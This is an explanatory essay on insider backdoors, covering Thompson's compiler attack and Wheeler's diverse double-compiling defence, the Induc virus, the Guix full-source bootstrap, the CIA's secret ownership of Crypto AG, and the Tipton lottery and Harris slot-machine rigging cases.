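A compiler with a backdoor can add hidden functions to the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself. The backdoor can then last for years without appearing in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how this works in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the published text of his Turing Award lecture. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a way to detect such a compiler using a second, independent one. Another defense is to build all of a system's software starting from a program small enough for a person to check by hand.

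### Why compilers depend on earlier compilers

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. The source code of a new C compiler, for example, is a C program, and an existing C compiler has to translate it before it can run. An older compiler usually compiled that existing one, and so on back to a first version that somebody wrote in another language.

Thompson uses a harmless example to show that a compiled compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. C programmers write \n to start a new line, and the compiler replaces it with the number for that character. The compiler's own source code has only a rule that amounts to "for \n, output \n", without the number. The rule works because the previous compiler already contained the number.

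Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to accept \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler would reject a rule containing \v, so the programmer first writes the number 11 in the source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler inserts it into the next one it compiles.

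### Thompson's three steps

Thompson planted a backdoor in the same way. First, he added a check to the C compiler that recognised the source code of Unix's login program. When the compiler compiled that code, it produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. The login program's source showed no sign of the backdoor, but anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice the check.

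He then added a second check, so that when the compiler recognised the source code of the C compiler, it inserted both checks into the new compiler. The inserted code has to include a complete copy of itself, or the backdoor would disappear after one generation. Thompson begins his lecture with a short program that shows how this is possible. The program stores most of its text as data and prints the data twice, once as a list of numbers and once as ordinary text. The two outputs together make up the program's full source code.

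Finally, Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and removed both checks from the source. Anyone who later compiled the clean source with the installed compiler would get another compiler with the backdoor.

An insider therefore needs to install a bad compiler only once, and colleagues who rebuild the software from clean source will spread the backdoor unknowingly. Reproducible builds don't expose it if everyone uses the same compiler, because every build will contain the same backdoor. Many projects test a compiler by having it compile itself repeatedly and checking that the output stops changing. Wheeler points out that a compiler with a backdoor can pass this test.

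Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system, but he couldn't remember which document it was and listed it as "Unknown Air Force Document". It was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), by Karger and Schell, two Air Force officers. They noted that someone could alter the compiler for PL/I, the language most of Multics was written in, so that it added a backdoor to the most privileged part of the system. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so the alteration could survive recompilation. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as the simpler backdoors they described, which they priced at under $4,000. They added that even several hundred times their estimates would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

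Thompson did test his compiler on colleagues. According to Wheeler, another group at Bell Labs used it without ever detecting the backdoor, and Thompson later gave assurances that it had never left the company. He had also altered the disassembler, a tool for examining compiled programs, to hide the added code. In *Trusting Trust*, online notes based on posts on the discussion site Hacker News, thaliaarchi reports instead that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it in a way that happened to remove the backdoor. Both accounts are second-hand, and both could be true if that person fixed the growth without realising what had caused it.

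### Would the backdoor survive changes to the source?

Thompson's checks look for particular patterns in source code, and programmers change compilers often. A check would probably fail to recognise a new version eventually, and that version and every compiler built from it would be clean. A check could also match the wrong program, or insert code that no longer works with the code around it, and the resulting errors might lead someone to investigate.

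Wheeler calls this problem fragility and argues that an attacker can work around it by planting several checks that recognise different parts of the compiler, and several backdoors in the programs it produces. If one backdoor survives, the attacker can use it to get back in and replace the others. Programmers who run into errors may also assume that the compiler has an ordinary bug and write their code to avoid it. The XZ case makes this believable, since testers saw warnings that the backdoor had caused and accepted an innocent explanation.

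But Wheeler didn't test how long such a backdoor would last in a compiler under active development. He also says attackers may limit the number of checks they plant, because each one makes discovery more likely. An insider who still works on the compiler has the best chance of keeping the backdoor working, because they can see changes coming and update it in time. The objection is much stronger for an outsider, who has to guess what future versions will look like.

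### Induc, a virus that spread through a programming tool

In 2009 antivirus companies discovered Induc, a virus that infected Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. Delphi includes code from its standard library in every program it compiles. As Lipovský explains in *Win32/Induc.C* (2011), the virus altered one of the library's files, so every program a developer compiled on an infected computer contained the virus. If another Delphi user ran one of those programs, the virus infected their copy of Delphi too.

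The first version did nothing except spread, which helped it go unnoticed for several months, according to Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009). The security company Sophos said it had received more than 3,000 different infected programs, as iTnews reported in *Vendors warn over Win32.Induc virus that attacks Delphi*. A more harmful version appeared in August 2011. It downloaded other malware, including a password stealer, from web addresses hidden in forum profile pictures. It also restored the library's source file after compiling the altered one, much as the tool in the SolarWinds attack later did with Orion's source code.

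None of these accounts suggests that an insider created Induc. Sophos' *New virus indicates that software houses may be unwittingly infecting customers* (2009) attributes its spread to software companies and in-house programmers who didn't know their tools were infected. An analyst at the security company SonicWall thought the virus's author was probably testing an idea or showing off, according to iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language*.

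Lipovský thinks Thompson's lecture influenced the virus, but Induc was simpler than Thompson's attack. It changed a library rather than the compiler. In the first version, anyone who opened the library's source file could read the virus's code. That version also worked only with Delphi 4 to 7. This is the sort of limit to expect if the fragility objection is right, although those Delphi releases evidently had enough users for the virus to spread widely.

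### Checking a compiler with a second one

Henry Spencer proposed the idea behind Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it.

Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source code, and T is an independent compiler for the same language. Write C(s, X) for the program that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, A is supposed to have compiled itself, and the tester first confirms that it can reproduce itself exactly, so that C(s, A) = A. An honest compiler passes this check, but so does one with Thompson's backdoor. The tester then takes these steps:

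1. Compile the suspect's source with the independent compiler: B1 = C(s, T).
2. Compile the same source again with the result: B2 = C(s, B1).
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 will almost certainly differ from A, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But if A is honest, the two should behave in the same way. In the same way, two C compilers may produce different programs for adding 2 and 2, but both programs print 4. Here the programs are themselves compilers, and their output is a compiled program. Given the same source s, an honest A and B1 should therefore produce identical files:

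B2 = C(s, B1) = C(s, A) = A

If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it adds the backdoor again whenever it compiles s. B1 came from T and doesn't contain the backdoor, so B2 is clean and differs from A. B2 serves as a trusted reference, which chip inspectors often lack. If a different compiler is supposed to have produced A, the tester uses that compiler's source in the first step and A's own source in the second.

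The method depends on several assumptions. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. T must translate the source correctly, including any unusual language features the source uses. Neither T nor the other tools and computers in the test may contain a backdoor that affects the result. T can be slow, and it can even be malicious in ways that don't affect this job.

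If B2 and A match and the assumptions hold, A does what its source code specifies. The source could still contain a backdoor, so someone has to read it. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with A or with one of the assumptions, but the cause may be innocent.

An attacker could defeat the test by planting a backdoor in T that has exactly the same effect on the result. But the attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with several others or write a private one. Using T for everything wouldn't remove the risk, because an attacker could then concentrate on T.

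Experiments in the 1980s found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs, so two compilers may be less independent than they seem. Wheeler replies that his test is meant to detect deliberate backdoors, and that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

The test also has to cover every release. An attacker could put the backdoor openly in the source of one version and remove it from the next. Reviewers who read only the later source would find nothing, but if the backdoored version had compiled that source, the resulting program could still contain the backdoor.

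### What Wheeler tested

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GNU compiler, GCC, as T. The files didn't match, and after much work he found two harmless causes. A bug made a self-compiled copy of tcc choose longer instructions than necessary. The compiler also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. After he corrected both problems, the files were identical.

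Wheeler then tested two small compilers for the language Lisp, one clean and one with a deliberate backdoor, both based on work by Wolfgang Goerigk. The backdoored compiler could reproduce itself from the clean compiler's source code. It compiled an ordinary mathematical function correctly, but its output for a sample login program differed from the clean compiler's. Wheeler's method produced a match for the clean compiler and exposed the backdoored one. A list of the differences showed that the backdoored compiler contained code to recognise the login program, which no normal compiler needs.

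The largest test used GCC's C compiler, with a compiler from Intel as T. Intel's compiler couldn't easily handle some newer versions of GCC, so Wheeler chose version 3.0.4. Again the files didn't match at first. GCC's build process was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it had copied one library from the previous stage. Once Wheeler made the process recompile the library, the files matched.

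These tests show that the method works on a large compiler and can catch a known backdoor in a small one, but not that the compilers people were using at the time were clean. Wheeler had hoped to check the copy of GCC distributed with Fedora Linux, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough information for anyone to recreate it exactly, so he built his own copy for the test.

### Building everything from 357 bytes

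Other programmers have tried to avoid relying on an existing compiler. Linux distributions usually start from a collection of ready-made programs, including a compiler, and use them to build everything else. For GNU Guix, this collection was about 250 megabytes. The Guix developer janneke wrote in *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) that even inspecting it was nearly impossible.

Guix reduced the collection in stages. In 2023 GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the chain of compilers for ordinary PC processors now started from hex0, a 357-byte program that turns each pair of base-16 digits it reads into one byte. Its own source is a list of such pairs with comments. One line, for example, contains only the pair 58 and a comment that this instruction gets the number of arguments. A person can compare all 357 bytes with this list, so GNU Guix's manual treats the compiled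 program as source code.

In the process the manual describes, hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which helps build the next, and so on up to a simple compiler called M2-Planet. Guix uses M2-Planet to build Mes, which includes a C compiler, and then continues with more conventional tools until it has a complete system.

Users still have to trust more than those 357 bytes. The 2023 change kept a prebuilt copy of Guile, the program that runs Guix's builds. The builds also need an operating system and a processor, and either could in principle alter the results. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. People also have to read the source code used at every stage. Even so, a C compiler built this way would be a good choice for T in Wheeler's test, because it doesn't descend from any of the compilers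 an attacker would be most likely to target.

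## Crypto AG: when the manufacturer is the insider

Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which governments used to encrypt messages to their embassies, armies and spies. In 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They sold many of its customers machines whose encryption American and German codebreakers could break. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Several employees noticed the weaknesses, some customers grew suspicious, and journalists reported the allegations in the 1990s. Proof of who owned the company became public only in February 2020.

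*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described the operation in the Washington Post, which had worked with the German broadcaster ZDF. The Post, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all had documents that included a 96-page history the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history German officials compiled in 2008. The other main source is *Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee searched Swiss intelligence files and questioned 32 current and former officials.

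### From a private understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, had made his fortune selling a portable cipher machine to the US Army in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he was developing a new model, the CX-52, which American codebreakers found hard to break. According to Miller, Hagelin agreed over dinner in Washington in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, in return for compensation. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes a looser arrangement, in which US officials rejected the proposed deal in 1951 and nobody ever put one in writing, but Hagelin acted as if it existed. The museum also reports that in 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he covertly sold 347 to countries that weren't supposed to get them, whereas Miller writes that he kept to the agreement from the outset.

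At this stage Hagelin was only withholding his best products. That changed in the 1960s, when electronics began to replace gears and he needed outside help. In 1967 the company launched the H-460. Its inner workings came entirely from the NSA, which later designed Dual_EC.

Hagelin was by then nearing 80, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and don't have to be registered in anyone's name. The same firm had hidden Hagelin's ownership since 1950, largely for tax reasons, according to Crypto Museum. Only one member of the new board, the manager Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement.

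In September 1993 the CIA agreed to buy the BND's half of Crypto AG for $17 million, and the museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The company was losing money by then and survived on American support. Current and former officials told Miller that the CIA sold off what remained in 2018.

The documents indicate that more than 120 countries used the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s, and name at least 62 customers, including Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The number of governments deceived must be lower, because the total covers years before the purchase and some friendly governments received secure machines. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western connections and never bought from it.

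### Weak encryption that looked strong

Many cipher machines generate a long stream of characters from a key and combine it with the message. The recipient's machine generates the same stream and removes it. In the mid-1960s the NSA analyst Peter Jenks realised that a skilled mathematician could design a circuit whose stream looked endless and random but repeated at fairly short intervals.

When a machine's stream of secret numbers repeats, a codebreaker can cancel them out. In a simplified example, the letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, and the machine adds 7 to one letter and, when the stream repeats, 7 to a later one. It turns D (3) into K (10) and M (12) into T (19). K and T differ by 9, as D and M do, so subtracting one encrypted letter from the other removes the 7. With long stretches of text, a codebreaker can look for pairs of plausible messages that have the right differences.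 Miller reports that the NSA's changes sometimes reduced months of work to seconds, although the agency still had to intercept the messages.

Miller distinguishes the weakened algorithms from a crude "back door" because the machines didn't reveal their encryption keys. They still count as a backdoor under the definition used here, because the designers hid the weakness to give themselves access. The backdoor needed no trigger, since every message was weakly encrypted. Using it also required no secret key, so another country that learned how the algorithms worked could exploit them too, as Switzerland later did.

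According to the BND history, the agencies eventually adopted two rules for rigged algorithms. The weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", which meant the stream would look random to customers, as Dual_EC's output did. It also had to be easy to pass off as a mistake if somebody found it, which made the backdoor deniable.

The company also made at least two versions of each product, one secure and one rigged, so one government's favorable test was no evidence that another government's machine was secure. Andreas Linde, who bought the international business in 2018, told Miller that its government contracts had reassured him because he assumed those customers had tested the products thoroughly.

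### The engineers who noticed

The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, but very few knew who owned it, among them the chief executives and some other managers. Engineers received algorithms from outside and were often told that they came from Siemens, the German industrial company that advised Crypto AG in return for 5% of its sales. This didn't explain why the algorithms had flaws that were easy to spot, or why managers wouldn't let anyone fix them.

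Peter Frutiger, a Crypto AG engineer, had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently repaired the machines there without permission. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious with Wagner because it would have preferred to keep Frutiger on the payroll and quiet.

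Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, the following year. NSA officials warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested several machines, including a teletype model. Spoerndli told Miller they became convinced they could break the teletype's code by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't read the messages. The factory had put it into 50 machines before executives found out. They returned to the rigged algorithm for the rest of the production run and sold the 50 secure machines to banks, which kept them away from foreign governments.

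Caflisch stayed at Crypto AG until 1995, though she says her questions weren't always welcome. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was imposing limits, and the explanation seems to have quietened them. Wagner's statement was true, and it accounted for what the engineers had seen without revealing the CIA's role.

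The agencies also wanted someone the engineers would find hard to contradict. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematics professor in Stockholm known for his work on cryptology, and the company made him its scientific adviser. Every six weeks he met American and German codebreakers, agreed on new designs with them and brought the blueprints back to the engineers. He also reassured suspicious customers. In 1982 Argentina concluded that its Crypto AG machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, so Widman went to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler. He assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

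### An arrest in Tehran

In 1986 President Reagan said publicly that the United States had precise evidence of messages between Libya and its East Berlin embassy about the bombing of a Berlin disco. Iran, which also used Crypto machines, knew that Libya used them and became increasingly worried. In 1992 the Iranian authorities arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the CIA or the weaknesses. The company paid $1 million for his release with money the BND secretly provided.

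Bühler came home in January 1993 suspecting that Iran knew more about his employer than he did. The company ended his employment that spring, and he took his suspicions to the press. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report with Frutiger, whose identity the program concealed. Michael Grupe, then chief executive, went on television to deny allegations he knew were true. The CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation.

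The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that NSA officials had visited Crypto AG in the mid-1970s, posing as consultants from a front company. They had given their real names, and an employee had written them down. At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended contracts during these years, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

### Why suspicion did not become proof

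As early as 1977, the company's former head of research and development told Swiss police that German and American intelligence services owned it and had ordered it to weaken machines for export. GPDel doesn't name him, but the date and the allegations fit Frutiger.

The police asked the army's signals office to investigate. The office recommended examining a suspect machine from abroad, since the machines used in Switzerland might be secure, but it couldn't get one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuit didn't match the description in the user manual, which could have meant tampering or just a documentation error. The police had already put off a criminal investigation, and the signals office turned to the security of Switzerland's own machines.

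The police tried again in 1994. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers, but only two could describe alleged manipulation, and the others had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, then closed the inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners. They also lacked some of the written evidence because, in the early 1980s, a CIA officer introduced to visitors as a historian had gone through Hagelin's papers with his permission and sent the incriminating ones to CIA headquarters.

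Customers had little reason to publicise their suspicions. The governments concerned stayed quiet even in 2020, and Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, called the revelations "not new news". Specialists had long suspected the company, but customers could dismiss a suspicion that the company denied much more easily than records of its purchase.

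### What Swiss authorities knew

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service could have settled the question in 1994. GPDel found that the service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. But the service told the police it had no evidence that foreign intelligence was behind the company. It also kept the truth from the defense minister, because it wanted to read messages encrypted on the weak machines itself and stay on good terms with the Americans. From the early 2000s, it obtained details of the algorithms with American consent.

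The committee treated this as cooperation between the two countries' services, so it concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities. It considered the cooperation lawful, but thought it wrong that no defense minister learned of it until 2019. In 2017 the head of Swiss intelligence had refused even to accept a written note on the subject. It remains unclear whether Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on the company's board, knew earlier. The CIA history and other files indicate that managers told him in 1994, but he denied it in 2020.

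GPDel found that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test what they bought and influence its design. It concluded that only domestic suppliers could provide the government with secure encryption. But the finding supports independent testing more than buying locally, because Crypto AG also made its rigged machines in Switzerland, and another Swiss company sold the government insecure devices.

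### The defense, and the evidence behind the story

Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA in the late 1970s, told Miller that he had no qualms about such a valuable source. He said the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about Iran's reactions during the hostage crisis. Widman saw himself as part of a critical struggle for Western intelligence. Swissinfo reported that Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss committee, called the eavesdropping a service to the country.

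German officials objected at the time that the Americans wanted to sell rigged machines even to allies. The value of the intelligence also doesn't resolve the complaint of employees such as Bühler, who unknowingly took risks. Spoerndli says he sometimes told himself it might be good for the United States to know what dictators were doing, but he now calls this "a cheap self-excuse". The two agency histories largely avoid the question of what the United States knew about atrocities by governments whose messages it was reading.

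Those histories have never appeared in full, because the source who supplied them allowed journalists to publish only excerpts. They are the main evidence for the purchase price, the source of the ransom money, the reason for Frutiger's dismissal, the warning about Caflisch, the details of Widman's recruitment and the two rules for rigged algorithms. They present the operation from its organisers' point of view. GPDel obtained the CIA history and judged it authentic, despite finding errors about Switzerland. Swiss files also support the central claims about ownership and weak machines, and Caflisch and Spoerndli described their own experiences in interviews. The evidence for the CIA's departure in 2018 is thinner, because it comes from unnamed officials and the history's account stops in 1995.

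Crypto AG's skilled engineers tested its products, and its managers reviewed their designs. Those reviews protected the backdoor, because the managers with the final say wanted the machines to stay weak and treated Caflisch's strong algorithm as a fault to correct. Only dissenting staff, customers or outside investigators could have exposed it. Frutiger did report it, but the police couldn't confirm what he told them, and the one Swiss agency that could have confirmed it kept quiet. Almost 50 years after the purchase, leaked records proved who owned the company.

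## Rigged gambling machines that passed inspection

Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit organisation in Iowa that ran games for 37 state and territorial lotteries and built the computers many of them used to draw winning numbers. Tipton wrote software for these computers and hid code in it that let him predict the results on a few dates. His brother and friends collected prizes from draws held between 2005 and 2011. In the early 1990s, Ron Harris, an engineer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, had altered slot machines he was supposed to check. Tipton and Harris deceived their own employers, whereas Crypto AG's owners wanted its products to be weak. Both men's changes passed the inspections meant to keep the games honest.

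### One evening a year

Anyone who knows the starting number, or seed, of a random-number program can predict its output, as with the generators in Juniper's firewalls. A fair draw therefore needs a seed that nobody can guess.

The fullest account of Tipton's code is *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), by an investigator at Wisconsin's justice department. Wisconsin's lottery had received three of the association's machines in 2004. When the consultant Herb Delahanty examined them years later, he found an altered file of program code called QVRNG.DLL. It normally let the machine draw random numbers as usual, but it switched to Tipton's routine when three conditions held:

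1. It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
2. It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
3. It was after 8 p.m.

The three days are 27 May, 23 November and 29 December in an ordinary year. In a leap year each comes one day earlier, which is why the altered Wisconsin draws include one on 22 November 2008. Wisconsin drew its Megabucks game every Wednesday and Saturday. In 2007 the three days fell on a Sunday, a Friday and a Saturday, so only the draw on 29 December qualified. Exactly one of the three days falls on a Wednesday or Saturday every year, except in years that begin on a Wednesday, when none does. Whether or not Tipton planned it that way, he could count on about one predictable draw a year out of 104.

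Tipton's routine calculated a pair of predictable seeds from facts he could know beforehand, including the range of numbers in the game, how many the machine would draw, and the machine's name. Megabucks players choose six numbers from 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible combinations, and the routine reduced these to a short list. Tipton probably needed a list partly because Wisconsin used two machines, and their different names would have produced different seeds.

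Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes told investigators how they used the backdoor. In December 2007 Tipton gave him several index cards with sets of numbers and said that one set would work, but that he must play them in the draw on 29 December. Rhodes drove to Wisconsin and bought tickets in several shops. One ticket had the winning numbers, 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49.

Those numbers look as random as any others. To someone studying a year of Megabucks results, the one altered draw would have looked just like the 103 unaltered ones.

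Delahanty thought that even someone with the file's source code couldn't have predicted the numbers without knowing each factor that went into the seeds. But unlike the keyed backdoor in XZ, this one didn't depend on a secret number, so anyone with one of the machines could recreate the conditions of a future draw and let the machine calculate the result.

### The draws and the money

The Colorado figures below come from CBS News' *FBI Missed Rigged Jackpot In 2006 Before Lottery Scheme Grew*, and the Wisconsin figures come from Freymiller. The Kansas and Oklahoma figures come from *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), which a lottery player filed in the Iowa District Court for Polk County.

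| Draw | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005 | Colorado Lotto | A friend of Tipton's brother Tommy collected $568,900 and gave him 90% of it |
| 29 December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes's company received $783,257.72 after tax |
| 22 November 2008 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Altered draw, but no known win by Tipton's associates |
| 27 May 2009 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Altered draw, but no known win by Tipton's associates |
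| 29 December 2010 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes had the winning numbers but didn't play them |
| 29 December 2010 | Kansas 2x2 | Two winning tickets worth $44,000 |
| 29 December 2010 | Hot Lotto, played in several states | Iowa refused to pay the $16.5 million jackpot |
| 23 November 2011 | Hot Lotto, ticket from Oklahoma | An apparent confidant of Tipton received $907,715 |

The petition and the complaint contain allegations, but The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that Tipton later admitted in court that he had tampered with the generators so that others could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas. The payments in the table total about $2.3 million. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Jackpot-fixing investigation expands to more state lotteries* gives $8 million, which seems to count the full advertised jackpots.

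Rhodes missed a second Wisconsin jackpot because he lost his nerve and played only some of the sets of numbers Tipton had given him. He bought the tickets on 28 December 2010 and later found the winning numbers among the sets he had left out.

Delahanty's list of Wisconsin draws may be incomplete. Two later dates, 23 November 2011 and 26 May 2012, also fit the calendar conditions, and the lottery kept the machines in service until 2013. The complaint doesn't explain why the list ends in 2010. The list begins in December 2007, shortly after Tipton helped update the machines' software, so he may have installed the altered file then.

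### What the outside check covered

The association usually sent the code for new machines to an outside body for verification before a lottery used them. Delahanty found that the file on Wisconsin's machines differed from the one the association would have submitted. ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging payouts* cites an Iowa investigator's affidavit, which says the code went onto the machine after a security firm had audited it. Wisconsin therefore ran a different version of the software from the one the auditors had approved, much as distributions built XZ from an archive that differed from the clean repository reviewers could read.

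Freymiller does not name the outside body or describe its tests, but documents about other products show what such checks usually involve. The gaming laboratory GLI based its *Certificate of Integrity* for an online gambling company's random number generator on statistical tests of the output and an inspection of the source code, and it limited its findings to the components it examined. An Oregon lottery rule, Trellis' *Requirements for Randomness Testing*, includes a test of whether each number is independent of the one drawn in the same position in the previous game.

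Such tests can catch a generator that favors certain numbers. Even if the laboratory had been given the altered version of Tipton's file, they would not have caught it on an ordinary day, when it did nothing. The 8 p.m. condition would also have kept it inactive during any test in office hours. Reading the altered source code could have exposed the three conditions, but the auditors had the clean version.

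Rhodes said Tipton told him that he had compiled the code in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, but had substituted his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. The story is second-hand, from a man who was cooperating with prosecutors, and Freymiller doesn't say what kind of checksum the auditor used. It's plausible if the checksum was simple, since a programmer can adjust unused parts of a file until the checksum matches. That wouldn't work with a modern cryptographic hash, so an auditor who compared the installed file's hash with the approved file's would have discovered the substitution.

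Testing could also have found the backdoor, because a date is much easier to search for than the 64-bit trigger of a hardware trojan. A tester could have set an installed machine's clock to each of the 104 draw evenings in 2007 and run each draw twice. On 29 December the two runs should have produced the same six numbers, which would happen on an unrigged machine about once in 14 million attempts. The tester would have needed access to the installed machine and a reason to suspect that the trigger was a date.

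### From the prize claim to the code

The FBI had an early chance to uncover the scheme. Around New Year 2006, Tommy Tipton, a judge in rural Texas, tried to exchange $450,000 in consecutively marked banknotes with a fireworks seller, who reported him. According to CBS News, Tommy said he had won the Colorado lottery and was hiding the money from his wife, and the FBI closed the case. The FBI never learned that Tommy's brother had built the machine that picked the numbers. The fireworks seller knew that the brother worked in the lottery business but didn't think to mention it.

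The investigation that led to Eddie Tipton began with the Hot Lotto ticket. In 2011, a man named Johnston phoned the Iowa Lottery and asked about claiming the prize through a trust. According to an excerpt in Business Record from a book about the case, the lottery's Mary Neubauer told him that Iowa law requires winners' information to be public. That December, a New York lawyer tried to redeem the ticket for a trust registered in Belize hours before the ticket expired, Grant Rodgers of the *Des Moines Register* reported. Neubauer later told The Gazette that she had dealt with more than 200 winners of $1 million or more and had never seen people behave this way.

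Iowa refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation because the trust's lawyers wouldn't say who had bought the ticket, according to the Daily Herald's *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017). The investigation stalled. In 2014 investigators released a video of a hooded man buying the ticket at a Des Moines petrol station, and colleagues recognised him as Tipton, whose job barred him from playing.

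A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, before anyone had found the code. Prosecutors argued that he had put a rootkit, a program that hides its own presence, on the association's computer and that it had then vanished without trace. CFJC Today's *Report says alleged lottery fixer acted alone* (2016) explains that they later dropped this theory in favor of the date-triggered code. Tipton's lawyer was probably right to call the rootkit "mythical", but he was wrong to conclude that his client was innocent.

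After hearing of the conviction, someone suggested that investigators look again at Tommy's Colorado win. The Gazette (2015) reported in October that Iowa had charged Eddie Tipton over earlier jackpots in Colorado and Wisconsin. To prove how he had done it, investigators needed an old machine. Iowa prosecutor Rob Sand and others located machines from around 2010, but these had been wiped when they left service, according to an interview published by A&E. Wisconsin, however, had locked its three machines in storage without wiping them, and state investigators collected them in September 2015.

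Delahanty reported his findings in January 2016. When he recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws on the original machines, they produced exactly the numbers that had won. According to the A&E interview, another specialist, Sean McLinden, worked out what the code did.

The suspicious claim on the prize therefore came four years before the suspicious code was found, and without it investigators might never have examined the machines. The code was also hard to find from inside. The association's own inquiry reported in April 2016 that Tipton had apparently acted alone if he was guilty, but that investigators had found no proof of manipulation and couldn't determine how he had done it.

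In June 2017 Iowa's Supreme Court threw out Tipton's 2015 conviction because the state had brought the charges too late. *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement* (Laird, 2017) reports the court's view that investigators had spent over three years on leads they could easily have followed earlier. Tipton pleaded guilty to a similar charge six days after the ruling and received a sentence of up to 25 years. *Convicted Lottery Scammer Tipton Out on Parole* (GGB News) reports that he has claimed to be innocent since his release on parole in 2022. The reproduced draws are strong evidence that somebody rigged the machines, and they don't depend on his confession.

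Following the money eventually worked because someone has to come forward to collect a lottery prize, but it failed for years first. Colorado paid a friend of the programmer's brother, and Wisconsin paid a Delaware company after a court case over who should receive the money. Following the money would be even less useful against the backdoors in XZ or Juniper's firewalls, because a person who secretly reads messages doesn't have to come forward.

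### When the inspector is the insider

Harris's job in Nevada was to look for flaws in the software of computerised casino games, which gave him access to the source code and a reason to handle the machines. Between 1993 and 1995 he altered some slot machines so that they paid out large sums when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence, and an accomplice helped him collect the money. Ordinary customers were very unlikely to enter this trigger sequence by chance, so the machines behaved normally for them.

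Harris then turned to keno, a game in which players bet on numbers that a computer will draw. He used his knowledge of the game's random-number generator to write a program that predicted the numbers. This didn't require a backdoor, so an inspector could have compared every byte of the keno machine with the approved version and found nothing wrong. As in Tipton's case, the attempt to claim the money exposed the scheme. In 1995 Harris's accomplice, Reid McNeal, tried to collect a large keno prize at Bally's casino in Atlantic City. Casino staff became suspicious and called New Jersey investigators, who traced the scheme to Harris.

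Players can't easily protect themselves against a dishonest inspector. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (2002), a law review article, points out that in most cases only the government can get the information needed to make sure that games are fair. If the government's engineer is cheating, players are usually relying on his own approval as evidence that a machine is fair.

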